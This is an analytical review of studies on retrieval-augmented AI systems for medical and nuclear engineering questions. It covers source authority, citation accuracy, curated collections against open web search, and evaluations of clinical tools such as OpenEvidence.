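Staff often use terms that a general model doesn't know. *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2025), a study of plant data at Ontario Power Generation, gives the examples of "WR" for a work request and "megger the motor" for testing its electrical insulation. Some acronyms have several meanings. In medicine, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. Putting every definition in the model's instructions doesn't work well, because too many definitions distract the model.

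The same researchers later built an assistant that expands acronyms before the search (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations*). A model rewrites each question in the vocabulary of the documents but leaves exact identifiers unchanged. The team found that answers improved most when it added plain descriptions to cryptic database tables and fields.

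In a pilot with 30 questions, precision at 5 was 0.72 with the assistant and 0.56 when people searched by hand. Among nine users, the median task time fell from 14.2 to 8.3 minutes. The pilot was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the precision gain, and it didn't separately measure the effect of expanding acronyms. The assistant failed to give the correct software screen for about one in five navigation questions.

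### Querying a database for current values

Some facts, such as a patient's latest creatinine result or the number of spare bearings in a plant's store, change too often for a document index. A system should look these up in the database that records them. A language model can write the query in SQL, the standard language for databases. But most users can't check SQL, and decades of changes have left many plant databases with confusing structures.

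de Costa and colleagues instead had experts approve a set of queries in advance, each packaged as a function. The language model chooses a function and fills in details such as an equipment number, and software checks their format before the query runs. This approach is known as function calling.

The researchers compared function calling with a system that wrote its own SQL, using GPT-4o for both. Plant experts graded the answers from 0 to 5 and scored function calling clearly higher. The SQL-writing system was often completely wrong. Automatic scores barely differed, for example 4.40 against 4.36 for faithfulness to the data. An answer that correctly reported finding no data received high automatic scores even when the data existed and the query had missed it.

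Function calling can still pick the wrong query. A question about the number of work orders for "SG2" might go to the equipment functions instead of the work order functions, although the system can try again. The tested system also could not chain queries, so it couldn't look up a machine's bearing type and then check the stock of that bearing. The test covered records such as work orders, not live instrument readings.

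### The right patient

Medical researchers use four elements, known as PICO, to define a clinical question. The same elements can test whether a study applies to a patient:

- **Population:** Were the participants similar to this patient, for example in age, disease and kidney function?
- **Intervention:** Did they get the treatment in question, at a similar dose?
- **Comparator:** Was the alternative one that this patient could choose?
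- **Outcome:** Did the study measure a result that matters to this patient?

A study with a stronger design can mislead more than a weaker one if it covers the wrong population. Randomised trials in adults show that aspirin relieves fever. In the early 1980s, case-control studies linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness, in children with flu or chickenpox. Ranking by study design alone would put the adult trials first, but the case-control studies were the better guide for a feverish child with flu. After health officials warned parents about aspirin, reported US cases of Reye's syndrome fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year from 1987.

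Common automatic tests of RAG systems can miss answers that describe the wrong patients. Zhang and colleagues, who built PICO categories into their sports rehabilitation system, note that such an answer can still be faithful to its sources and similar to the expected answer. Testers therefore need to check the population separately.

### The right plant

A nuclear equivalent of PICO could use these four checks:

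| Check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reactor type | The system applies a boiling water reactor's procedure to a pressurised water reactor |
| Unit, meaning one reactor at a site | Unit 2 has a new valve, but the answer gives unit 1's setpoint |
| Operating mode | The answer gives the full-power relief pressure for a cold reactor |
| Date | The answer gives a limit from before a licence amendment |

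Patient and plant checks call for different kinds of ranking. A soft weight suits patients because their similarity is a matter of degree, and a trial in 60-year-olds may still be useful to a physician treating a 50-year-old. A setpoint for unit 1 either applies to unit 2 or doesn't, so a hard filter is usually better for plants, provided the labels are correct. The exception is a question about why a limit exists, for which a document about another reactor may be a good source.

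### RADIANT-LLM

*RADIANT-LLM* (Ndum, Tao and colleagues, March 2026) presents a system built around exact values and traceable sources. The system answers questions about nuclear safety, security and safeguards (measures to stop the diversion of nuclear material to weapons).

A version gate allows only approved, current documents into the collection. This excludes superseded guidance, including any older revision that a plant's licensing basis still requires. The benchmark did not test the gate because none of its questions required choosing between a current document and an outdated one.

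Each passage keeps its document's title, authors and date, and answers cite pages and figures. A vision model describes every figure in words so that a search can find it. If a question needs a figure and the search returns none, the system abstains.

The quality of these descriptions greatly affects the answers. On 15 questions about three textbook pages, GPT-4o scored 0.63 for correctness when it used its own descriptions of the figures and 0.87 when it used those of the stronger GPT-5.2. GPT-4o's descriptions had left out dimensions printed on a diagram.

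Human experts scored the answers on five measures:

- **Context precision:** how correct the answer is, in its explanation and its numbers. Despite its name, it doesn't measure the retrieved context.
- **Citation precision:** the share of citations that support at least one claim in the answer.
- **Citation hit:** whether the answer cites at least one of the places that the experts had identified in advance.
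- **Hallucination rate:** the share of claims that are false or that the evidence doesn't support.
- **Visual recall:** the share of the necessary facts from figures that appear in the answer.

Context precision is lenient about numbers. For a correct value v* and an answer v, the numerical score is:

1 − |v − v*| / |v*|

If the correct limit is 2,200 °F and the answer is 2,420 °F, the numerical score is 0.9. The explanation usually counts for 60% of the total, so with a correct explanation the answer scores 0.96 overall. If an answer gives several values for one quantity, only the closest counts. An engineer would regard 2,420 °F as wrong, so a test of exact values should also report how many are exactly right.

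The main test had 12 questions, all from one 27-page report on designing a storage facility for used nuclear fuel. Ndum and colleagues added other documents in steps until the collection reached 250 sources and 16,141 pages. They report that context precision and visual recall stayed between 85% and 98%. Most runs were in or above that range, but in one of two runs with 100 sources, context precision fell to 60% and visual recall to 8%, and 47% of the claims were unsupported. A repeat with the same settings scored 94% for context precision and had no unsupported claims. They attribute the bad run to randomness in how language models generate text, but a user who asks only once can't tell whether they got a good run or a bad one.

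One question was what a doorway monitor must do to detect smuggled plutonium. The requirement includes the amount of plutonium, the shielding around it, the confidence of detection and the permitted false alarm rate. In the bad run, RADIANT-LLM left out the false alarm rate, although the report was in its collection.

The researchers also put the 12 questions to three other systems based on GPT-5.2. RADIANT-LLM used the older GPT-5 and 250 sources to write its answers.

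| System | Context precision | Citation precision | Citation hit | Hallucination rate | Visual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT-LLM | 0.875 | 0.862 | 0.833 | 0.083 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT with web search | 0.779 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.577 |
| Texas A&M University's chat service, no web search | 0.467 | 0 | 0 | 0.398 | 0.560 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 0.468 | 0.583 | 0 | 0.486 | 0 |

RADIANT-LLM's lead in citation hits is unsurprising because its collection included the source report, whereas the other systems had to find it online or answer without it. A fairer test would have given the report to every system. ChatGPT with web search made slightly fewer unsupported claims than RADIANT-LLM, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that accuracy requires a dedicated local system. With only 12 questions, one bad answer can change an average by 8 points.

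### Fine-tuning or retrieval: an operator examination

A developer can train technical knowledge into the model instead of retrieving it. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) compared the two approaches on 697 questions from 14 past papers of the exam's general section. Human candidates needed at least 80% to pass.

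The model was Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on one workstation without a network connection. For retrieval, it used keyword search over seven engineering handbooks from the US Department of Energy. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained it on 3,577 other questions from the NRC's question banks, with explanations written by a stronger model. They also tried including retrieved passages in the training data. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the number of papers passed in brackets.

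| Model | No retrieval | Retrieval, fixed-length chunks | Retrieval, chunks by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.9% (0) | 62.3% (0) | 64.6% (0) |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6% (4) | 79.8% (8) | 77.6% (5) |
| Fine-tuned with retrieved passages | – | 77.5% (5) | 75.5% (4) |

Fine-tuning helped about twice as much as retrieval, and the two together worked best. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from test questions similar to those in the training set, because the NRC took most exam questions from the same banks. The researchers removed exact duplicates from the training set but not reworded versions.

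Splitting the handbooks by section worked better than fixed-length chunks for the original model, but worse after fine-tuning. The differences were only about two points, but a developer who fine-tunes a model should test the chunking again. Retrieval with fixed-length chunks lowered the original model's accuracy on questions with figures from 71% to 63%. The retrieved passages contained only text, so they added no visual information.

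The exam covers general physics and equipment but excludes technical specifications and emergency procedures, so these results don't show that fine-tuning is better for looking up setpoints. A model can learn how a relief valve works from training, but it can't cite a page for a setpoint it learned that way, and the setpoint may be wrong after the next licence amendment.

### Questions that need several documents

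To determine whether an emergency cooling design meets section 50.46, a reader may need to find a requirement in one chapter of a safety analysis report and a specification in another. Jeon and colleagues built an agent for such questions. It starts from the table of contents, uses what it has found to choose what to read next, and stops after four rounds, or earlier if it judges the evidence sufficient.

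They tested the agent on 200 questions about two chapters of NuScale's report, 512 pages in total. It answered 81.5% correctly, according to a majority vote of three language models. A version that chose each step without considering the evidence it had collected scored 43.5%. RAPTOR, an existing method that searches summaries as well as the original text, scored 75.5%, and the agent's lead over it could be due to chance.

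The agent's clearest advantage was on questions answered from tables, where it scored 86% against RAPTOR's 68%. Its software extracts each table's rows and columns as structured text, which keeps values with their headings. RAPTOR did slightly better on questions that needed only text.

The benchmark provides little evidence of whether the agent can detect a design that breaks a rule. The correct answer was "yes" for 98% of the questions that asked for a judgement, because a safety analysis report describes a design meant to comply. Always answering "yes" would give the right verdict more often than the agent, whose accuracy on these questions was 92%.

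An optional feature labels the relationships between passages, such as "satisfies" or "violates". It used "violates" three times, twice for equipment outside the scope of a seismic requirement. The researchers present the labels as useful flags for a reviewer, but equipment cannot violate a requirement that does not apply to it. A system that checks compliance needs a separate label for "does not apply".

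The scoring was also strict about wording. In one case, the expected answer gave the pressuriser's volume as 578 cubic feet, and the judges marked the agent wrong when it gave the same figure but also gave the volume of one part. Jeon and colleagues attributed 29 of 38 errors to differences like this. The opposite problem matters more in practice. The judges marked another 38 answers correct although the agent had not retrieved all the evidence for them, so an engineer could not confirm those answers from the retrieved passages alone.

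## Curated collections, open web search and false signs of authority

A retrieval system can rank only the documents in its collection, and no later step can recover a document that was left out. The choice of collection is therefore the strongest judgement about authority in the system's design. It is also the hardest for users to notice, because they never see what is missing.

### Curated articles against the open web

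Einarsson and colleagues measured the effect of this choice by having Google's Gemini models answer 287 questions for the Icelandic service twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged any cited source they judged unfit.

| Measure | Curated articles | Open web |
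|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Accurate, if it answered the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if it answered the question | 87% | 72% |
| Cited at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

The curated articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they missed much of the current debate. The model usually reported when they didn't cover a question instead of guessing, and its answers to the questions they did cover were at least as good as those based on web pages. The last row isn't a fair comparison, because reviewers could flag a curated article only as outdated and a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness.

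The researchers take their idea of a trustworthy source from journalism. They separate edited news outlets, which are supposed to check facts and cover several sides, from outlets that mainly promote a viewpoint. The reviewers most often complained that a source was partisan, an opinion piece, or a second-hand report when the original was available. The researchers concede that people disagree about what makes a source trustworthy, and that whoever keeps an approved list gains editorial power.

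Medicine and nuclear engineering can't adopt this definition unchanged, because editorial standards reveal little about a trial's methods or a rule's legal force. But in both fields, as in news, one label for a whole website can be too coarse. Every complaint that Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, was untrustworthy concerned opinion pieces from the public, not its own reporting.

Instructing the model in its prompt to prefer a list of trusted sites raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. A developer who wants a system to use only approved sites should put a hard filter in the search tool.

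### Using both and labelling the answer

A system could search the curated collection first and use the web only when the collection can't answer the question. The Icelandic results allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Of the 179 questions for which reviewers assessed both versions of the answer, 82 got an answer only from the web and 8 only from the curated articles. A combined system would have needed the web for a little under half of the questions. If 35% of those web answers had a flagged source, about 16% of all answers would have one, compared with 35% for web search alone.

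This estimate assumes that the system can detect when the collection does not answer a question. In the study, 70% of curated answers contained a disclaimer about missing material, although only about half failed to answer the question. A system that switched to the web at every disclaimer would use it for 70% of questions, and about 25% of all answers would have a flagged source.

The system should label each claim with its source and review status, because one answer may draw on both the curated collection and the open web. Labels such as "Hospital protocol, approved March 2026" and "Public web page, not reviewed" are more useful than a general warning at the end. The system can also send curators a list of the questions that needed a web search, so they can fill those gaps in the collection.

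For a nuclear requirement, the system should abstain instead of switching to the web. A web search might find another plant's technical specifications or an old copy of the right ones. The web is less risky for background questions, such as how a type of valve works.

### Checking what a page claims

When a system has to search pages that nobody has vetted, it can check their claims against medical literature. Upadhyay and Viviani (2025), in *Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG by prioritizing topical relevance*, describe a method that scores topic and factual accuracy separately:

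1. The system searches PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and selects the ten sentences closest to the question. It lowers a sentence's score if it names different drugs or diseases.
2. A language model writes a 64-word answer from these sentences, with references.
3. The system compares each web page with this reference answer. It scores whether the page agrees with the answer (stance) and how similar the two are in meaning.
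4. It combines these scores with a BM25 score for topic.

With the weights the researchers chose, the formulas are:

accuracy = 0.65 × stance + 0.35 × similarity

score = 0.45 × topic + 0.55 × accuracy

Suppose someone asks whether 5G antennas cause COVID-19. The table shows invented scores for two pages, with the topic score rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Page | Topic | Stance | Similarity | Accuracy | Final score |
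|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog claiming that they do | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Health agency page explaining that they don't | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The blog would rank first on topic alone, but the health agency's page ranks first overall. Most of the blog's accuracy score comes from its similarity to the reference answer, and a page can use the same words as that answer and still contradict it.

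Upadhyay and Viviani tested the method on two public collections of web pages and news articles. The scores below are for the top five results and are higher when pages are both on topic and credible.

| Method | 50 medical conditions | 46 COVID-19 topics |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Best earlier method, which checks pages directly against papers | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| New method, using Llama 3 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

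The earlier method already achieved more than half of the gain over BM25, so checking pages against papers at all matters more than having a model write a reference answer. The language models tested are now old, and newer ones may write better reference answers.

This method ignores who published a page, so a copied logo doesn't raise a page's rank and an accurate blog can rank high. But it relies on the papers behind the reference answer. If one of them is fraudulent, the system will give higher ranks to pages that repeat its fraudulent claims.

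### What general AI search cites for health

General AI search tools answer health questions without a curated medical collection, but ChatGPT cites mostly well-known institutions. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) asked it 100 common health questions in January 2026 and classed 75.7% of its 615 sources as institutional, or 64.2% without Wikipedia and news media. BrightEdge reported in *ChatGPT's top five health sources are government and hospital* (2026) that ChatGPT's five most-cited health sites in the United States in August all belonged to government bodies or hospitals. Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that government health, research and regulator sites were still rising in its US citation ranks in October. However, most ChatGPT answers for logged-out free users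 involved no web search.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for 3,481 health questions in September 2026. The overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five results. They cited videos and commercial publishers such as WebMD more often than the ordinary results did, and academic and government sites less often. Their sources scored lower on four of six credibility criteria, but the differences were small.

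YouTube was the most-cited site in a study of 50,807 German health searches, with 4.43% of citations, while government bodies and academic journals together had about 1% (Deda, 2026, *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*). Of the 25 most-cited videos, 24 came from medical channels such as hospitals, but those 25 made up less than 1% of the YouTube links. Deda's company and BrightEdge both sell tools for tracking visibility in search, so they have an interest in showing that citations matter.

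These percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies' categories differ. Deda counts private medical practices and pharmacy chains among the more reliable sources, while Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, count private practices as commercial. They asked three tools the same 20 English questions about mental health in mid-2026. Commercial sites made up 25.7% of citations in Google's AI Overviews, and government sites made up 26.4% of those in ChatGPT. Adding "List your Sources" to the question barely changed the mix of sources.

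The topic of a question can affect the quality of the sources as much as the choice of tool does. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. Of 5,025 links, 23.4% went to businesses selling treatments. The share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. Clinics that sell an unproven treatment have a strong reason to publish pages about it, while health agencies may have little to publish. A system that retrieves the closest matches will then return mostly sellers' pages.

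Whether a type of source is suitable also depends on the question. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a table that scores each type of source from 1 to 5 for each subject, so a personal blog can be acceptable for cooking but not for medicine. A panel of ten specialists checked the scores for each subject. Under these scores, 27.1% of the sources in 761,495 citations from ten models were unsuitable. A developer could use such a table instead of a single source prior for each source type.

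Models that cited suitable sources did not always represent them accurately. Only 8% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% misrepresented the source. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. Both are older models. Models from the same company had similar results, which suggests that the company's search tool matters more than the model.

Better citations may not lead to better answers. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements in Google's overviews. Overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the rest, and those without citations scored about the same as those with them. This may be because the model bases its answers largely on its training data and finds citations afterwards. A developer can test this by replacing the retrieved documents with ones that give a different answer.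 If the model's answer stays the same, improving the ranking will not help.

### How signs of authority mislead

Good sources can lack some signs of quality. Jacques and colleagues found that 71.1% of the commercial health pages that ChatGPT cited stated that a medical professional had reviewed them, compared with 13.4% of government pages and 11.4% of journal articles. A score that rewarded such statements would favour commercial sites over health agencies. Only 13.3% of pages from medical institutions listed references, while every encyclopedia page did.

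Authors can buy other signs of authority. Predatory journals charge them to publish but do little or no peer review, so the label "peer-reviewed" means little in those journals. Paper mills sell fabricated studies, some of which appear in established journals. In 2023, the publisher Wiley retracted more than 8,000 papers from its Hindawi journals, many of them linked to paper mills. Automatically assigned evidence levels don't filter out fabricated studies, because a made-up randomised trial gets the same label as a real one.

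Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher in Sweden, showed how easily a scholarly format can mislead AI systems. She invented an eye disease called bixonimania and described it in fake preprints (papers posted online before peer review). ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated the false information, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). Smithsonian Magazine reported that she told the podcast *Science Quickly* she hadn't expected the systems to give preprints so much weight.

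*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints in a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. Before the retraction, a system that excluded all preprints could still have found the disease in a reviewed article. Two or three such articles would also look like agreement between sources.

A copied name or logo can make a page look official to a reader, and a similar name can confuse a search system even when nobody intends it. When Nguyen and colleagues asked about anxiety drugs, one answer cited Wikipedia's page on mayonnaise alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. They found no harmful lookalike pages, but warned that someone could exploit this confusion.

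Companies also write pages mainly so that search systems will find them. In the stem cell study, 17.3% of the for-profit links led to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism, not stem cells. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells just to appear in related searches.

In 2012, South Korea shut down two nuclear reactors after investigators found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts. A search system would have attributed those certificates to the organizations named as issuers, and only those organizations could have confirmed that they were forged.

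### Defences at the point of entry

The best time to check a document's origin is before it enters the index. Once it is indexed, a false label can raise its rank, as in the test that labeled misleading health documents with better source types.

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the exact web address to a verified publisher | Lookalike sites and copied logos | A bad page on a genuine site |
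| Checking a digital signature | Forged or altered documents | A false document that its real publisher signed |
| Checking the journal against a register, such as the Directory of Open Access Journals | Many predatory journals | A fabricated paper in a listed journal |
| Checking for retractions | Papers already known to be unsound | Fraud that nobody has found yet |
| Human approval | Odd or unsuitable documents that pass the other checks | Errors that the reviewer misses |

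To sign a document digitally, a publisher uses a secret key to create a code from the document's exact contents. Anyone can then check the code with the publisher's public key, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Einarsson and colleagues point to Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording a file's origin. A signature proves who issued a document but doesn't prove that its claims are true.

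A journal can appear in PubMed without being sound. PubMed includes MEDLINE, whose journals the US National Library of Medicine selects for quality, but it also includes papers that authors deposited because their funders required it. A developer should therefore check whether MEDLINE covers the journal.

Hospitals don't have the staff to approve millions of papers one by one, so a hospital can let in papers from approved journals automatically and have a pharmacist approve every document that sets a dose. A nuclear plant can restrict its index to procedures that have passed document control.

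### Who gains from the selection

Licensing deals affect what a medical tool can search. The tool OpenEvidence has partnerships with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*. *OpenEvidence* (Philip and Kurian, 2026) presents these partnerships as a way to ensure high-quality content. Such deals can give physicians answers from full papers that they couldn't otherwise read. They can also unintentionally favour the partners, because a licensed full paper has more chances to match a question. It supplies dozens of chunks, including tables of doses and side effects, while an abstract supplies one or two.

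Quinnipiac University's medical librarians couldn't establish whether OpenEvidence searches full papers or mostly abstracts, or whether its collection includes retracted or paper-mill studies. They also compared its business model with that of UpToDate, an older reference tool written by physicians. UpToDate charges individuals $219 to $579 a year, so it loses customers if its quality drops. OpenEvidence is free for US health professionals and earns money from advertising, which the librarians warn could influence its results. They report no case in which it did, and the company has an advertising policy.

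Outsiders could test for both kinds of influence. They could ask a fixed set of questions before and after a licensing deal and count how often the tool cites the new partner. They could also count mentions of a drug before and after an advertising campaign for it. A change would not prove bias, since the new content may be better, but physicians could then judge the cited papers.

There is a good case for using a journal's prestige as a sign of quality. Leading medical journals can afford statistical reviewers and reject most of the papers they receive, and their many readers tend to notice errors quickly. Getting a fabricated study into such a journal is also harder than posting it as a preprint. A retrieval system already has the journal's name, so using this signal takes almost no extra work.

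But a particular paper may be less reliable than its journal's reputation suggests. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine that claimed to cover about 96,000 patients with COVID-19. It retracted the study two weeks later because independent reviewers couldn't verify the data. The journal's prestige probably helped expose the problem quickly, but a retrieval system that ranked papers by prestige would have put the study near the top during those two weeks.

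Journal prestige is most useful as a tie-breaker when a retrieval system has little information about a study's methods. Once the system has assessed the sample size and risk of bias, adding points for the journal mostly counts the same quality twice. It also penalises good studies in specialist or regional journals.

### Whom the collections leave out

That penalty matters most for patients whose conditions or countries get little attention from leading journals. A collection limited to large trials in famous journals could have nothing on a rare disease. A hospital that treats patients with rare diseases should add a specialist source such as Orphanet, a European reference on these diseases.

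A guideline from a rich country can also be sound but impossible to follow elsewhere. If it recommends a CT scan within an hour, a clinic without a scanner needs different advice. A local guideline may have weaker evidence but suit the clinic better, so the collection should include both and record which country and level of care each was written for.

Language creates a similar gap. Nguyen and colleagues translated three of their questions into six other languages. ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English but 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers cited no sources. Answers in Spanish often relied on translated US government pages, which may list services that don't exist in Mexico or Spain. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that better search alone won't solve this, because the authoritative pages don't exist in some languages.

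In nuclear engineering, the NRC publishes millions of pages that anyone can download, while many industry standards are sold under copyright. A system built from free documents may contain the rule that makes a standard binding but not the standard itself. It may also contain a lot of American material that an engineer in Finland or South Korea can't use. In both cases, the system should identify the missing document instead of answering from the closest one it has.

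## How tools in use perform and who checks their answers

Even a good collection of sources doesn't guarantee a well-supported answer. Pharmacists who tested the medical search engine OpenEvidence found mistakes in its doses for a heart drug, including one that was dangerously high, according to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). When they asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply to the question. Checking that the cited papers exist would not reveal either kind of mistake.

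A test of a tool's sources can ask four different questions, and a good result on one says little about the next.

| Question | How to test it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist? | Look up its title and identifier | It may be weak or off the subject |
| Is it of good quality? | Grade the study, or check the rule's legal force and date | It may not contain what the answer claims |
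| Does it support the claim? | Compare the claim with the cited passage | The claim may not fit this patient or plant |
| Does the answer help the decision? | Compare decisions made with and without the tool | Better decisions on paper may not carry over to practice |

### Does the source exist?

Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and analysed all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. When a check finds no cases, a rule of thumb for the upper limit on the true rate is 3 divided by the number of items checked, so fewer than about 0.06% of OpenEvidence's citations on similar questions are likely to be fabricated.

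Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals, which is some evidence of their quality. Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references support the tool's clinical claims.

Some general chatbots have done worse. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covers 2,736 references that the chatbot gave for 70 orthopaedic recommendations. The chatbot made up 7% of them, and only 49% were correct in every detail. More than a third had the wrong PubMed identifier, which can lead a reader to a real paper on another subject. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* covers questions about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. Reviewers verified all 47 of OpenEvidence's references but classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as fabricated. The general models in both studies are now old.

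Software can catch most fabricated references before a user sees them. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) looked up each identifier in PubMed, which takes less than ten seconds. The software should also check that the title matches, because a valid identifier can belong to another paper.

### Does it support the claim?

The same researchers separately had GPT-4.1 compare 200 claims from their own rare-disease system with the abstracts it cited. GPT-4.1 flagged 1% of the abstracts as contradicting the claim. This is only partly reassuring, because an abstract that doesn't address a claim doesn't contradict it either.

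Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models the same sections of four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models answered 222 questions and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked that each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether the quotation alone supported the whole claim. The table covers five of the models.

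| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Suppose an answer states that adults aged 40 to 75 with diabetes should take a moderate-intensity statin, but the quotation cited for it reads only "moderate-intensity statin therapy is recommended". This supports the treatment but doesn't show whom it is for. A physician would have to open the guideline to check the ages.

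The sections each model had read usually contained the missing support (last column). Claude Opus 5's low score therefore reflects incomplete quotations much more than unfounded claims, and a developer could correct many of these quotations with a second search. The questions came from the guidelines, so models may find less support for questions physicians ask in practice.

### Scoring quality and support together

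A source can be excellent but irrelevant to the claim, or support the claim fully but be unreliable. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, offer a measure that covers both. They split an answer into single claims and, in one version of the measure, score each claim by its best citation:

score = (1/N) Σ max(support × quality)

N is the number of claims. Support measures how fully a cited source backs the claim, from 0 to 1. Quality is a weight the tester assigns to the source. The table applies the formula to an invented answer about the anticoagulant enoxaparin.

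| Claim | Cited source | Support | Quality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Drug label | 1 | 1.0 | **1.0** |
| Common side effect | Blog | 1 | 0.4 | **0.4** |
| Lower dose in kidney disease | Trial of a different drug | 0 | 0.9 | **0** |
| When to stop before surgery | Guideline | 0.5 | 1.0 | **0.5** |
| When to stop before surgery | Blog | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The four claims score 1.0, 0.4, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.475. Ignoring quality would give 0.75, because three of the four claims each have at least one source that fully supports them. Averaging the quality of the five citations and ignoring support would give 0.74. Both look acceptable, even though the answer has no valid source for the kidney dose.

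A single score can hide the reason for a poor result. An answer fully supported by blogs would score 0.4, and so would an answer with only two of its five claims supported, even if the sources were perfect. Testers should therefore also report support and quality separately.

A companion measure uses a list of facts that a good answer should contain, so it also penalises omissions. If experts list five facts and an answer gives only two of them with valid citations, to sources weighted 1.0 and 0.4, the answer scores (1.0 + 0.4)/5, or 0.28.

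Martin and colleagues let the tester set the quality weights, and they used the unweighted measures in their comparisons with human judgement. For nuclear questions, the tester would need different weights for requirements and explanations.

The researchers also found that people's general ratings of articles AI systems had written from videos were almost unrelated to other people's checks of whether the videos contained each claim. The average rank correlation was 0.12. The test covered only ten topics, but it suggests that readers can like an answer without noticing that its sources don't support it.

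### General models against medical tools

In June 2026, Eric Oermann of NYU Langone and colleagues published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* that challenged the value of specialised medical tools. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against three general models on 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (MedQA) and 500 items that measure agreement with expert clinicians (HealthBench). TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives these scores:

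| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Peer reviewers objected that the answers to these public tests may have been in the general models' training data, so the researchers added 100 questions based on ones physicians had asked a language model. Twelve clinicians took part, and three of them rated each answer without knowing which system had written it. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) lists their criteria as correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. The three general models again scored higher, both on average and on most individual questions. The two medical tools did about as well as Google's AI Overviews.

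Both companies rejected the study. UpToDate objected to its small sample and the lack of a rigorous standard for correct answers. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because it had refused the researchers' request for access to its software for an in-house medical AI. Oermann replied that the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests as the journal and their institution required.

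A second study that month found the opposite. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which systems had written them. Their main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence scored highest on all five criteria, with +25 points for accuracy and +39 for source quality.

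| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' questions | 100, from a hospital version of ChatGPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method | Score each answer separately | Choose between two answers |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
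| Better rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

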